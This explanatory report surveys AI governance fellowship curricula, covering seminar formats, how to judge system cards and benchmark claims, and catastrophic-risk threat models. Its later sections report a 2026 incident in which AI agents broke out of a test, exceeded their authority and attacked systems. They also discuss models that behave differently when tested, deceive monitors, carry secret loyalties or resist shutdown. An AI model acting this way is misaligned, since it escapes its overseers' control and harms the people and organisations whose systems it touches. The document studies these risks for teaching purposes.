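# What AI governance fellowships teach: seminar curricula and the skills they aim to build

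## What AI governance fellowships are and how a seminar runs

AI governance is the work of deciding which laws, institutions and agreements should shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. An AI governance fellowship is a selective, time-limited programme that trains people for that work. Some include a paid post. Universities, think tanks, non-profits and student clubs run these fellowships, and applicants range from undergraduates to congressional lawyers. Most centre on a seminar in which participants read set texts, discuss them in a small group and write something short. A facilitator leads the discussion, usually without lecturing.

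The seminars deal mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models count as frontier changes as better ones are released, and some writers narrow the term to models whose abilities could seriously endanger the public. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of critical systems. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover. The seminars leave out much of what companies mean by "AI governance". For example, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, a free online course from a non-profit, doesn't cover corporate compliance or firms' internal rules on using AI.

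### Kinds of programme

Organisers use "fellowship" for anything from a weekly dinner with readings to a salaried post in the US Senate. The programmes are easiest to tell apart by what participants gain: an introduction to the subject, a credential for their CV, a job, or a piece of research.

A reading-group fellowship is an introductory weekly discussion group, usually organised by students. QuASI, a student group in Queensland, runs *Reading Fellowships*, which are structured reading groups that meet for two hours a week. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, at Harvard, lasts eight weeks and includes a meal. Admission is selective, and in the past the organisers have accepted about half of more than 100 applicants.

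In a cohort course, a small fixed group reads the same material online and meets for live discussion. BlueDot Impact's cohort courses are free, with about eight people in each group. Its governance course requires no technical qualification. BlueDot does not call the course a fellowship, and warns applicants that it includes no full-time research placement. The course takes 40 hours, more than twice as long as the Harvard group, which is called a fellowship.

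Programmes for serving officials have to fit around their jobs. GovAI, a non-profit research centre that began at Yale in 2016, holds its U.S. AI Policy Program on weekday evenings for staff of the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* brings conservative policy professionals to a Washington think tank over lunch or in the evening. The *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy met on Fridays from 4:30 to 7:00 in the spring of 2026 for congressional staff. Because of government ethics rules, GovAI plans to keep each dinner at or below $20 and tells participants to ask their own ethics office whether they may accept it. Participants in these programmes gain knowledge, contacts and a credential. GovAI's participants may list its programme as complete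 on a résumé only if they attend at least nine of the 12 sessions, write an op-ed or a short policy memo (a document that sets out a problem, the options and a recommendation for a decision-maker) and pass an interview-based exam.

Placement fellowships train people briefly, then place them for a longer period in a government office, legislature or think tank. According to Rutgers, the Horizon Fellowship, for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, offers ten weeks of part-time remote training followed by one to two years of funded work. In Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, the 2027 training runs from January to March and ends with a weekend in Washington. Fellows are matched with host organisations in April and May and start their posts around the summer. They receive a salary only once the post starts, so the training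 has to fit around another job or a degree. TechCongress (2026) brought its technologists to Washington in January for three weeks of orientation, and they then interviewed with congressional offices.

In research fellowships that include a seminar, fellows spend most of their time on a project. The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, run by a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), opens with two weeks of training, briefings and round tables in Washington. Fellows then work under a mentor for ten weeks, either on research or on practical tasks such as running workshops. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* paid $21,000 for three months.

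A few programmes fit none of these kinds. The Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy scheduled its first AI fellowship for September 2026, and Opportunity Desk published the call in June as *Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy (SGP) AI Fellowship Program 2026* (2026). Fellows would spend three full-time weeks in Washington attending lectures, seminars and talks by guest speakers, ending with group projects such as a model law. The fellowship does not include a job or research post. It resembles a summer school, such as the one for graduate students that Brown University planned for July 2026 and Columbia University advertised. That programme was to start with a week of seminars in Providence, followed by a stay in Washington.

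| Programme | Length and hours | Who takes part | Cost or pay | What participants must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISST, Harvard | 8 weeks, 2 hours a week | Students, in small groups | A weekly meal | Come to the meetings; no outside work |
| BlueDot Impact, Frontier AI Governance | 6 units in 6 days or 6 weeks, about 40 hours | Engineers, policy professionals and people considering a career change | Free | Prepare for 4–5 hours a unit, then join a 2-hour discussion |
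| GovAI, U.S. AI Policy Program | 12 weeks, 5 hours a week | US government and think-tank staff | Free, with dinner for those in the room | For the résumé line: 9 of 12 sessions, a memo or op-ed, an exam |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 8 weeks, 2–3 hours a week, plus a weekend retreat | Conservative policy professionals | Free; $1,500 stipend | Attend every session and the retreat; write a memo or do a project |
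| Johns Hopkins | 3 weeks, full time | 20–25 people early in their careers | Free travel, lodging and meals | Read a good deal beforehand; complete a group project |
| Horizon Fellowship | 10 weeks part time, then a placement | Junior, mid-career and senior entrants to policy | $78,000 to $190,000 or more a year once placed | Complete the training; match with a host |
| TechCongress | 3 weeks of orientation, then a placement | 16 technologists in 2026 | A term in a congressional office | Complete the orientation; interview with offices |
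| IAPS | 3 months, full time | Up to 45 fellows | $18,000 or $24,000 | Carry out a project and present it |

### One week of a seminar

BlueDot publishes its units online, so readers can follow one from the reading to the comments. The fourth of the six units covers an intelligence explosion, the sharp acceleration that could follow if AI systems took over much of AI research.

Participants start by reading alone. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* lists six required texts and allows 3 hours 40 minutes for them. Much of the reading is excerpts. Participants read the introduction, one later section and a chapter of their choice from one long essay, and the executive summary and six pages from a think-tank report. The course's author has added notes to several texts, and the notes include opinions. One text proposes that rival states deter each other by threatening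 to sabotage each other's AI projects, and in the note beside it the course's author gives the opinion that this is roughly how things already stand. The note helps newcomers see why the text matters, but it also gives them a verdict before they have read the argument.

In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise*, participants then take the governance proposal that has convinced them most so far and assume that the explosion has begun. They identify what would break first, and how. They then redesign the proposal to survive, specifying the authority, information and capacity it would need, and check whether the new design concentrates power dangerously. They write a one-page brief on what the proposal must become and what the change would sacrifice. This stage includes another 15 minutes of reading. BlueDot budgets four to five hours for all of a unit's preparation, which leaves between five minutes and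 a little over an hour to write the page, a tight limit for such a difficult task. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?*, which covers models that anyone can download, leaves more time for writing. Participants read for 2 hours 50 minutes, then write a page stating a position and the strongest argument against it.

In a guide written for BlueDot Impact, a facilitator of its biosecurity course recommends sending participants a reminder two days ahead and finding out who is preparing which exercise, so that they don't all prepare the same one. The facilitator also recommends writing out your own answers, because it is hard to challenge someone else's without having done so. During the session, participants keep their cameras on and raise a virtual hand to speak. After someone has talked for a minute or two, the facilitator raises a hand too, and the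 speaker has about 30 seconds to finish. People who have not prepared must rebook. The facilitator used to let them listen silently, but stopped because they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared the next time as well.

The discussion follows a timetable. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, from the March 2024 run of a course on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), sets out a session of an hour and 50 minutes. Participants write down their open questions for five minutes, read one another's for two and discuss them for eight. They then write alone about the main question for five minutes, discuss it in pairs for nine and discuss it as a group for 12. After a break, there is a 45-minute role-play in which a company will release a very powerful AI system tomorrow and the group must decide what to do about it. Each person ends by writing down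 takeaways and feedback.

Whole-group discussion totals 49 minutes in that plan, or about six minutes per person in a group of eight. Shy participants benefit because everyone writes something down before anyone speaks. But the facilitator has hardly any time to explain points that the reading left unclear. The governance course also uses role-play. In its first discussion, participants sit on an imaginary oversight board, and BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* refers back to that board at the start of the second unit.

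Participants get comments on their written work largely from each other. For the last unit, BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point* has each person spend an hour or two writing out their beliefs and career plans, then share the document with the group for comments and submit it. The group, friends or the chatbot Claude then act as a "red team" and look for the strongest case that the plan is wrong. Peers can find flaws in an argument, but they are less likely to know whether a memo would be useful to a senator, since a group may include nobody who has worked for one. Programmes with more staff per participant can give better feedback on this. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, the summer 2026 version of its programme, 20 fellows each had a mentor's guidance on a two-page memo or an equivalent project. IAPS fellows meet a mentor and a manager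 every week.

### What the hours allow

Where participants do the reading makes a large difference to what a seminar can teach. BAIST, a student group at Brown University, sets aside about an hour for reading and an hour for discussion in each session, and requires no work outside it. BlueDot's participants arrive having prepared for four or five hours. Reading in the room ensures that nobody starts the discussion unprepared, and lets a student with a full timetable commit to one evening a week, but it limits depth. At an hour a week, the required texts for BlueDot's unit on the intelligence explosion would take nearly four weeks. BAIST covers the European Union and China in a single session, so each gets perhaps half an hour of reading. That is enough time to learn that the EU has a general law on AI and roughly what it is for, but far too little to work through the law's articles and see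 which of them bind a particular company.

The gap widens over a whole programme, with about nine hours of reading for BAIST's nine sessions and about 36 for GovAI's 12 weeks. Experienced participants do not always read more than students. The Foundation for American Innovation expects only 30 to 60 minutes of preparation a week from its policy professionals, or four to eight hours in all, and relies more on its speakers, retreat and memo.

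Writing is the hardest thing to fit in, because a memo needs a draft, a reader and a second draft, and a programme without homework has no obvious place for them. Even GovAI requires only one short piece in 12 weeks. Pace also affects how long participants have to reconsider their views. BlueDot teaches the same material either over six weeks or in six days of six or seven hours each, which leaves a week between units in the slower version but only a night in the faster one.

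Good facilitators are also scarce. The *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*, run by Northwestern's AI Safety & Governance student group, meets for about an hour a week and could take more people if it had more experienced facilitators. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Safety* offered facilitators £27 to £40 an hour to lead groups of five to eight, and supplied discussion documents so that they did not have to create each session from scratch.

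Five subjects recur across all these formats. Participants learn enough about the technology to judge a test of an AI model, as in BlueDot Impact's *Independent Evaluations*, or a developer's own report on one. They study threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could occur and what could stop it. They learn how legislatures and agencies make rules. They compare proposals for governing AI, as in BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, and write about them. They also practise dealing with people and organisations with a stake in the outcome, through role-play or by mapping who has influence in Washington. The time given to each subject varies widely. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* gives two of 12 weekly classes to computing and AI, one to catastrophic risk, six to company policies, audits and law, and three to research and writing. TechCongress devotes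 its three weeks almost entirely to Congress.

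## Technical AI literacy for people who will not build models

A congressional staffer who works on an AI bill has to know roughly how developers make a model, what they need to make one, and how far to trust a test of it, but doesn't have to write code. Governance fellowships teach technical material at about that level and give it little time. A draft syllabus from AISST, the Harvard student group, covers machine learning in its first week with four items totalling just under an hour. GovAI teaches officials how developers build general-purpose systems and what goes into them, including energy, chips and data centres. In the ILINA seminar, Abungu starts with more basic material, in a class on what a computer is and how it works.

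### Networks, computing power and chips

Technical teaching usually starts with the neural network, the kind of program behind current AI. AISST and Abungu both assign a 2017 video by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, which explains a network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel, passes numbers through layers of simple units and produces a score for each digit from 0 to 9. Each unit adds up the numbers from the layer before, giving some more weight than others. The digit network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, most of them these weights, while large language models have billions.

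Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the network's first answers are guesses. The training program measures how wrong the answers are as a single number, the loss. It calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Engineers call the calculation backpropagation and the stepping gradient descent. A language model learns in the same way by predicting the next piece of text. Its developer then trains it further, for example on human ratings of its answers. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so even its developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

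AISST assigns only the first 12 and a half minutes of the video. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a syllabus for a technical fellowship, includes the next two videos in the series, which cover gradient descent and backpropagation. Its optional preparatory week takes more than two and a half hours, including an hour on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Later weeks cover reading a network's internal workings and supervising models that may be deceptive. A policy student who watches only the Harvard excerpt will know that a network has weights but may have only a vague idea of how training sets them.

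AISST's second item is Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020). The triad is algorithms, data and computing power. Computers run algorithms that learn from data. This framework suits policy seminars because each part calls for different policies. Algorithms spread through published papers and the people who write them, so immigration and research funding matter. Privacy and copyright law affect data. Computing power, or "compute", depends on physical chips, which are harder to copy and easier to count.

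Compute gets the most attention because models have become more capable as developers have used more of it. A bigger network can capture more patterns, and more data gives it more to learn from, but both require more calculation. AISST assigns two short pieces from 2023 on this. One illustrates how far deep learning had come, and the other uses four charts to argue that progress was unlikely to slow. Neither replaces the underlying measurements. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, when the developer spent the compute efficiently. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. The technical syllabus lists a talk by Kaplan as further reading.

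Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but the formula doesn't show at what loss a model will be able to find a serious software flaw, a limit that matters for policy. Compute also matters after training, because a model can use more or less of it to reason about a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on one test of puzzle games, the same model scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum. It scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", so more reasoning didn't always raise the score. Introductions from 2023 predate most of this work.

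The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia is the largest designer, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. Operators install the chips in data centres that need a lot of electricity. A government that wants to influence who trains large models therefore has only a few companies to deal with. This is the starting point for compute governance, which is policy that works through chips and data centres. Abungu's class moves to policy almost at once. Its required texts are a literature review on compute governance, an essay against a non-proliferation approach to AI misuse, and articles of EU law. Participants would learn more about what governments might do with the supply chain than about how it works.

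### What a test can show

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which compare models using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. AISST spends half an hour of its fourth week on a 2023 paper about evaluations for extreme risks. Abungu assigns much more: 78 pages of a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the AI company Anthropic's account of the difficulties of red teaming.

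The most useful idea in this part of the curriculum is that a test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, it has shown it can do it. A failure proves much less, because the testers may have written poor instructions or withheld a tool, and somebody else may get a better result next month. An official who hears that a model failed a test for dangerous abilities should therefore ask how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

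According to the same paper, misuse by people is easier to test for than harm from a model pursuing its own aims. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. MAIA, a student group at MIT, expects participants in its technical course to explain why this "evaluation awareness" threatens the validity of tests. Policy participants need to understand the idea at least as much, because they will be reading reports that a model behaved well in tests.

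### The first unit of BlueDot's course

BlueDot Impact says that some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks will help on its governance course, and participants start judging what developers say about their models in the first unit. BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card* examines a security incident from summer 2026. The incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

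Participants start by reading the main findings and limitations section of an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They look for the evidence that the agents coordinated with one another, and note what METR left unresolved or outside its scope and what else a government or oversight body would need to know. BlueDot calls the investigation the closest thing to an independent account, which suggests it may not be fully independent.

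Participants next read four sections of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published two months after the incident. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Two of the four sections, on the company's internal use of the model and on unintended communication between agents, are OpenAI's public answer to the incident. The other two are the safety overview and a section on monitorability, meaning how well people can oversee what a model is doing. BlueDot allows 50 minutes for the investigation and the card together.

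Participants read the card as if they had to brief somebody important the next day. They examine the evidence, including what OpenAI claims the model can do, which tests OpenAI or others ran, what the results were, and whether the methods are sound. They also consider what the company plays down, noting what the card puts up front, what it buries, how it treats the incident, and where it becomes vague. Finally, they look for subjects it omits, which is much harder for newcomers, who may not know what a fuller card would contain. BlueDot offers Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview as optional reading for comparison.

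The unit opens with a template called Evaluating Claims, which participants apply to at least one of OpenAI's claims about either internal use or communication between agents. Working on a single claim keeps the exercise manageable and stops participants from just deciding whether they trust OpenAI in general.

Such reading can show both strengths and gaps in the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the same model. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows people's intentions. In support, it describes a new test, informed by the incident, of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so in 0% of cases. This is a large improvement on a relevant test, but the sentence reporting it doesn't make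 clear whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If Astra had them, the comparison is unfair. A careful reader would also note that OpenAI built the test itself, and would ask how many trials it ran, since a model that passes 100 out of 100 could still fail about 3% of the time.

Four sections make a manageable assignment, but they leave out much of what a card normally covers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's later card for GPT-6.2, which has separate sections on biological threats, cyber threats and the risk of AI improving itself. A Senate aide working on biosecurity would need the section on biological threats far more than the one on agents' communication.

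### Three questions for a claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offers a method for the same job. It tells policymakers to ask what exactly the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The first question includes deciding whether the claim is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or a construct, an abstract quality they can only infer, such as intelligence. Claims about constructs need much more evidence, and developers often base them on a test of something narrower.

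For the third question, the brief gives five checks, each a kind of "validity":

- Content: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion: do its results agree with an established measure?
- Construct: does it measure the intended ability, or something else, such as skill at taking tests?
- External: do the results hold in other settings?
- Consequential: does the evaluation take account of what happens when people act on its results?

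The paper applies these to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To support the claim that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences, a test would need to cover more fields and include open-ended questions. The claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported, because GPQA doesn't test reasoning in areas such as logic puzzles or philosophy. The paper describes its ratings as subjective, and two careful readers could disagree about the second claim.

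The method works just as well on a newer result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must explore, work out the goal and plan. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, according to *Results* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. In the same announcement, ARC Prize also reported a score of 70.3% for the model on its standard setup. Mowshowitz (2026) covers the announcement in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

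The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it can remember. In the standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. The percentages measure how efficiently a model plays compared with a human baseline, not just how many games it finishes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

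| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only (July 2026) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official score (July 2026) | 7.8% | No official score |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The 100% result supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can play these games very efficiently when it has OpenAI's memory features, because the test measured exactly that.

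Suppose the claim is about how fast OpenAI's models are improving. ARC Prize's list of results shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, without labeling the setup. Subtracting one from the other gives a rise of 92 points in eight weeks, but the rise on the standard setup was about 55 points, which is still very large. The adapted setup understates the next improvement. GPT-6.2 looks hardly better than GPT-6 on it because GPT-6 had almost reached the maximum, while the standard setup shows a gain of 7.6 points.

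Human-level general intelligence is a construct, and neither score can establish that the model now has it. ARC Prize counts Astra's results as real progress towards general ability but does not claim that the model has reached it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most problems outside a game lack.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which test setup is right. After GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard approach without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

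Both are right, but about different questions. Comparing companies requires testing each model under the same conditions. Someone asking what a product can do, or how dangerous it might be, should look at the best result anyone has obtained, because a test gives only a lower bound on capability. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because every model needs some software around it to take the test, and the 62.7% came from a harness too.

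### Old introductions and new system cards

AISST's draft and BlueDot's first unit each take about an hour. The Harvard list uses introductory readings, mostly from 2020 to 2023, to explain what AI is made of. BlueDot's 2026 readings, an investigation and a system card, give participants practice in questioning a company. BlueDot's course used to be closer to the Harvard approach. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a reading list from its governance course, includes OpenAI's 2018 charter. A system card gives readers more to check than a charter does, because it reports what a company tested rather than what it intends.

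The introductions have aged unevenly. The triad is still a sound description, and the 2023 argument that progress was unlikely to slow has held up well. But a reader who knows only those charts has missed three years of results and would have little idea how much a score can depend on reasoning time or a harness. System cards go out of date much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a group that began BlueDot's six-week course in mid-October would have finished with a card for an older version of Astra.

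BlueDot Impact revises the unit to keep it current. An earlier version of the opening page, *State of Play at the Frontier*, assigned an essay on how fast AI might take off and an overview of AI governance. *Beyond Corporate Promises* now lists as optional a think-tank report it once required, on how governments can act on companies' safety assessments. Frequent revision takes staff time that a student group may not have, and people who take the same course a few months apart may read different things.

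The card is easy to replace, though, because the questions about evidence and omissions work on any company's card, and someone who has learned to ask about the harness can ask about it for the next benchmark. BlueDot's unit lacks an introductory hour of explanation. A participant with no background could read about monitorability without knowing how training shapes a model, or why its developers can't look up what it will do. The older introductions would fill that gap well if a facilitator supplied recent figures.

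Neither approach ensures that participants can judge a test. They can easily learn that "benchmarks have validity problems" and say so about every benchmark, which takes no more judgment than believing them all. Someone who understands the point can name the particular claim a score fails to support and describe a result that would support it. Abungu tells participants to read the texts before asking an AI for a summary, to make notes and to form their own opinions, which should help. In GovAI's interview-based exam, the examiner can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds memorised. A governance course at Stanford, which two of the HAI brief's authors help to teach, expects students to engage with the problem of designing meaningful evaluations. Designing a test checks understanding better than writing a critique does, because the student has to decide what would count as success.

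Even a good reader will often be unable to check a developer's claims from public information. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21% using the information released with them. For the remaining claims, the most useful thing a participant can produce is a precise list of what to ask the company for: the number of trials, the settings, the safeguards in place and the name of whoever ran the test.

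## Threat models of catastrophic risk

A test result helps a policymaker only when it bears on a particular way that harm could happen, so seminars teach participants to build threat models. A complete threat model identifies who or what causes the harm, the steps that lead to it, the conditions each step needs, and the points where somebody could stop it. In one fraud that companies already face, a criminal clones an executive's voice, phones a finance clerk and orders a transfer. This requires recordings of the executive and a clerk who can move the money alone. Software that detects cloned voices would help until the clones improved, but requiring a second person to approve large payments works however good the clone is. Someone worried about "deepfakes" in general might never think of that rule.

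There has been no AI catastrophe to study, so participants build threat models partly from inference. Researchers also disagree on how to classify the risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys earlier schemes, one with two types of existential risk and another with six types based on accountability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. Seminars often add gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone seizing it.

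### From a map of threats to a plan of defence

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is an introductory cohort course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the spring 2026 version, participants had 55 minutes to map the threats and 35 minutes to rank them. Each participant then studied one of four threats: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure. The next unit covered defences.

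Participants spent the 55 minutes on five texts listed in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, including a survey of catastrophic scenarios, an article on bioterrorism and a paper on coups. Ranking threats means judging how likely each is, how bad it would be, how soon it could happen, and how much extra work would change the outcome. Participants did this before they had studied any threat closely, so some probably ranked first the threat whose text had persuaded them most. According to the course page, they will leave with "an opinion on which threats matter", which is about as much as the timetable allows.

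Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. BlueDot Impact compares it to a nuclear reactor, which has both backup cooling and a containment vessel. The spring course used three layers: prevent dangerous training, constrain dangerous capabilities, and withstand dangerous actions. If each layer failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail one time in a thousand. But an AI system able to deceive its testers might also deceive its monitors, causing two layers to fail for the same reason.

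By late September BlueDot Impact had changed the sequence. All participants now study loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, then bring the arguments together. A unit on strategies, which includes a session on objections, has replaced the layers. Participants can compare threats better when they have all read about the same three, but gradual disempowerment and infrastructure no longer have their own sessions.

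### Deliberate misuse

Misuse threat models start with a person or group that wants to cause mass harm but lacks the skill or the staff. An AI model provides the missing skill or labour, the attacker carries out the plan, and society's defences fail to contain the damage. According to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), developers' safety policies often consider two versions of this threat: cyberattacks, and attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

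BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* assigns *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* as a reading on engineered pandemics. The best objection to this threat model is that a lack of information is seldom what stops an attacker, who also needs practical skill, materials and time to work unnoticed. The research organisation RAND tested part of this objection in a 2024 study, which MIT's fellowship lists as further reading for *Week 4*, a session on threat models. Teams planned a hypothetical attack with or without a language model, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were.

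The RAND study used models that are now very old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Failing to rule out help is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, but it weakens the case for relying on the RAND result today. MIT lists the review as further reading, and BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club* has discussed two of its sections.

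AI could supply labour as well as skill in attacks on infrastructure, for example by searching many systems for flaws at once. BlueDot usually assigns *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* on this topic. The objection is that defenders can use the same tools and search their own code before an attacker sees it. Bengio's review did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more. This objection is weakest where operators leave old industrial equipment unpatched for years.

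The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face showed that AI can carry out a cyberattack on its own. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and executed. Because no person had set out to attack Hugging Face, the incident bears more directly on loss of control than on misuse.

### Loss of control

MIT's session bases its account of loss of control on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence does not guarantee good values, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of many different goals to require the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. A system can't finish any task if people switch it off. In the full scenario, developers build a capable system whose aims they cannot inspect, the system resists correction, and it gains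 enough power that people cannot reverse the result.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), which BlueDot assigns and MIT lists, explains how AIs could carry out the last step, defeating humanity, without the superhuman intelligence that other versions assume. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Those copies would then rely on their numbers and coordination.

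Critics answer that the argument describes an imagined agent with one fixed goal. Developers train real models on human text and human ratings, and these models may have no lasting goal. Even a system that had one would need money, access and time to pursue it. Bengio's review concluded that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

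Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face locked the last of the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI noticed six days later, after other agents had broken into its own systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The July incident was fairly low on both scales. It showed that agents can far exceed their authority without their developer noticing, but gave little sign that they were seeking lasting power.

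### Concentration of power and gradual disempowerment

A coup has always required many people's cooperation, and soldiers or officials can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examines what happens when AI can do their jobs. The plotters need AI systems that obey them, either openly or through loyalties a developer has secretly built in. They also need a lead over everyone who might oppose them. BlueDot Impact assigned the paper in its option on power concentration.

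The weakest part of this threat model is its assumption that one group would have a large enough lead in AI. A group with slightly better AI than its rivals would still face courts, armed forces and companies with strong AI of their own. Defenders of the threat model reply that automated AI research could widen the gap quickly, and that outsiders might not see it happen inside a company.

A coup by AI systems with secret loyalties doesn't fit neatly under either misuse or misalignment, because the AI does what the plotters want but betrays everyone else who relies on it. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), which BlueDot also assigns, proposes dropping the distinction between the two. The distinction still helps a regulator decide whether to check the user or the model.

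*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over institutions without anyone plotting it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, since a firm that keeps slower human managers loses business. By the time most people object, they may lack the economic or political power to change course.

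An obvious objection is that people can have power without working. Pensioners, for example, vote, own property and live well in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners depend on institutions that working people still run, and that no country has tested what happens when hardly anyone is needed. The early steps in this scenario are easy to observe, but nobody knows whether they lead to people losing power.

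### Conflict between states

In the usual war model, one state believes that a rival is about to gain decisive military power from AI. It sabotages or attacks the rival's projects while it still can, and the rival retaliates. BlueDot Impact's governance course covers a proposal for deterrence through sabotage from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. BlueDot's note on the text lists three weaknesses: the red lines are unclear, states can't easily observe one another's progress, and sabotage only delays that progress. The first two also make a mistaken attack more likely.

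History gives some reason to doubt this threat model. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. A leader would have to be very sure that AI would be decisive before starting a war over it. But a cyberattack on a data centre is a much smaller step than a nuclear strike, and it could escalate into a larger crisis.

Efforts to reduce one risk can increase another. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low in a world where states deter each other through sabotage, but the risk of war as high. They favour an international halt to frontier development and give it their best ratings, though these ratings are their own judgments.

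### When AI does AI research

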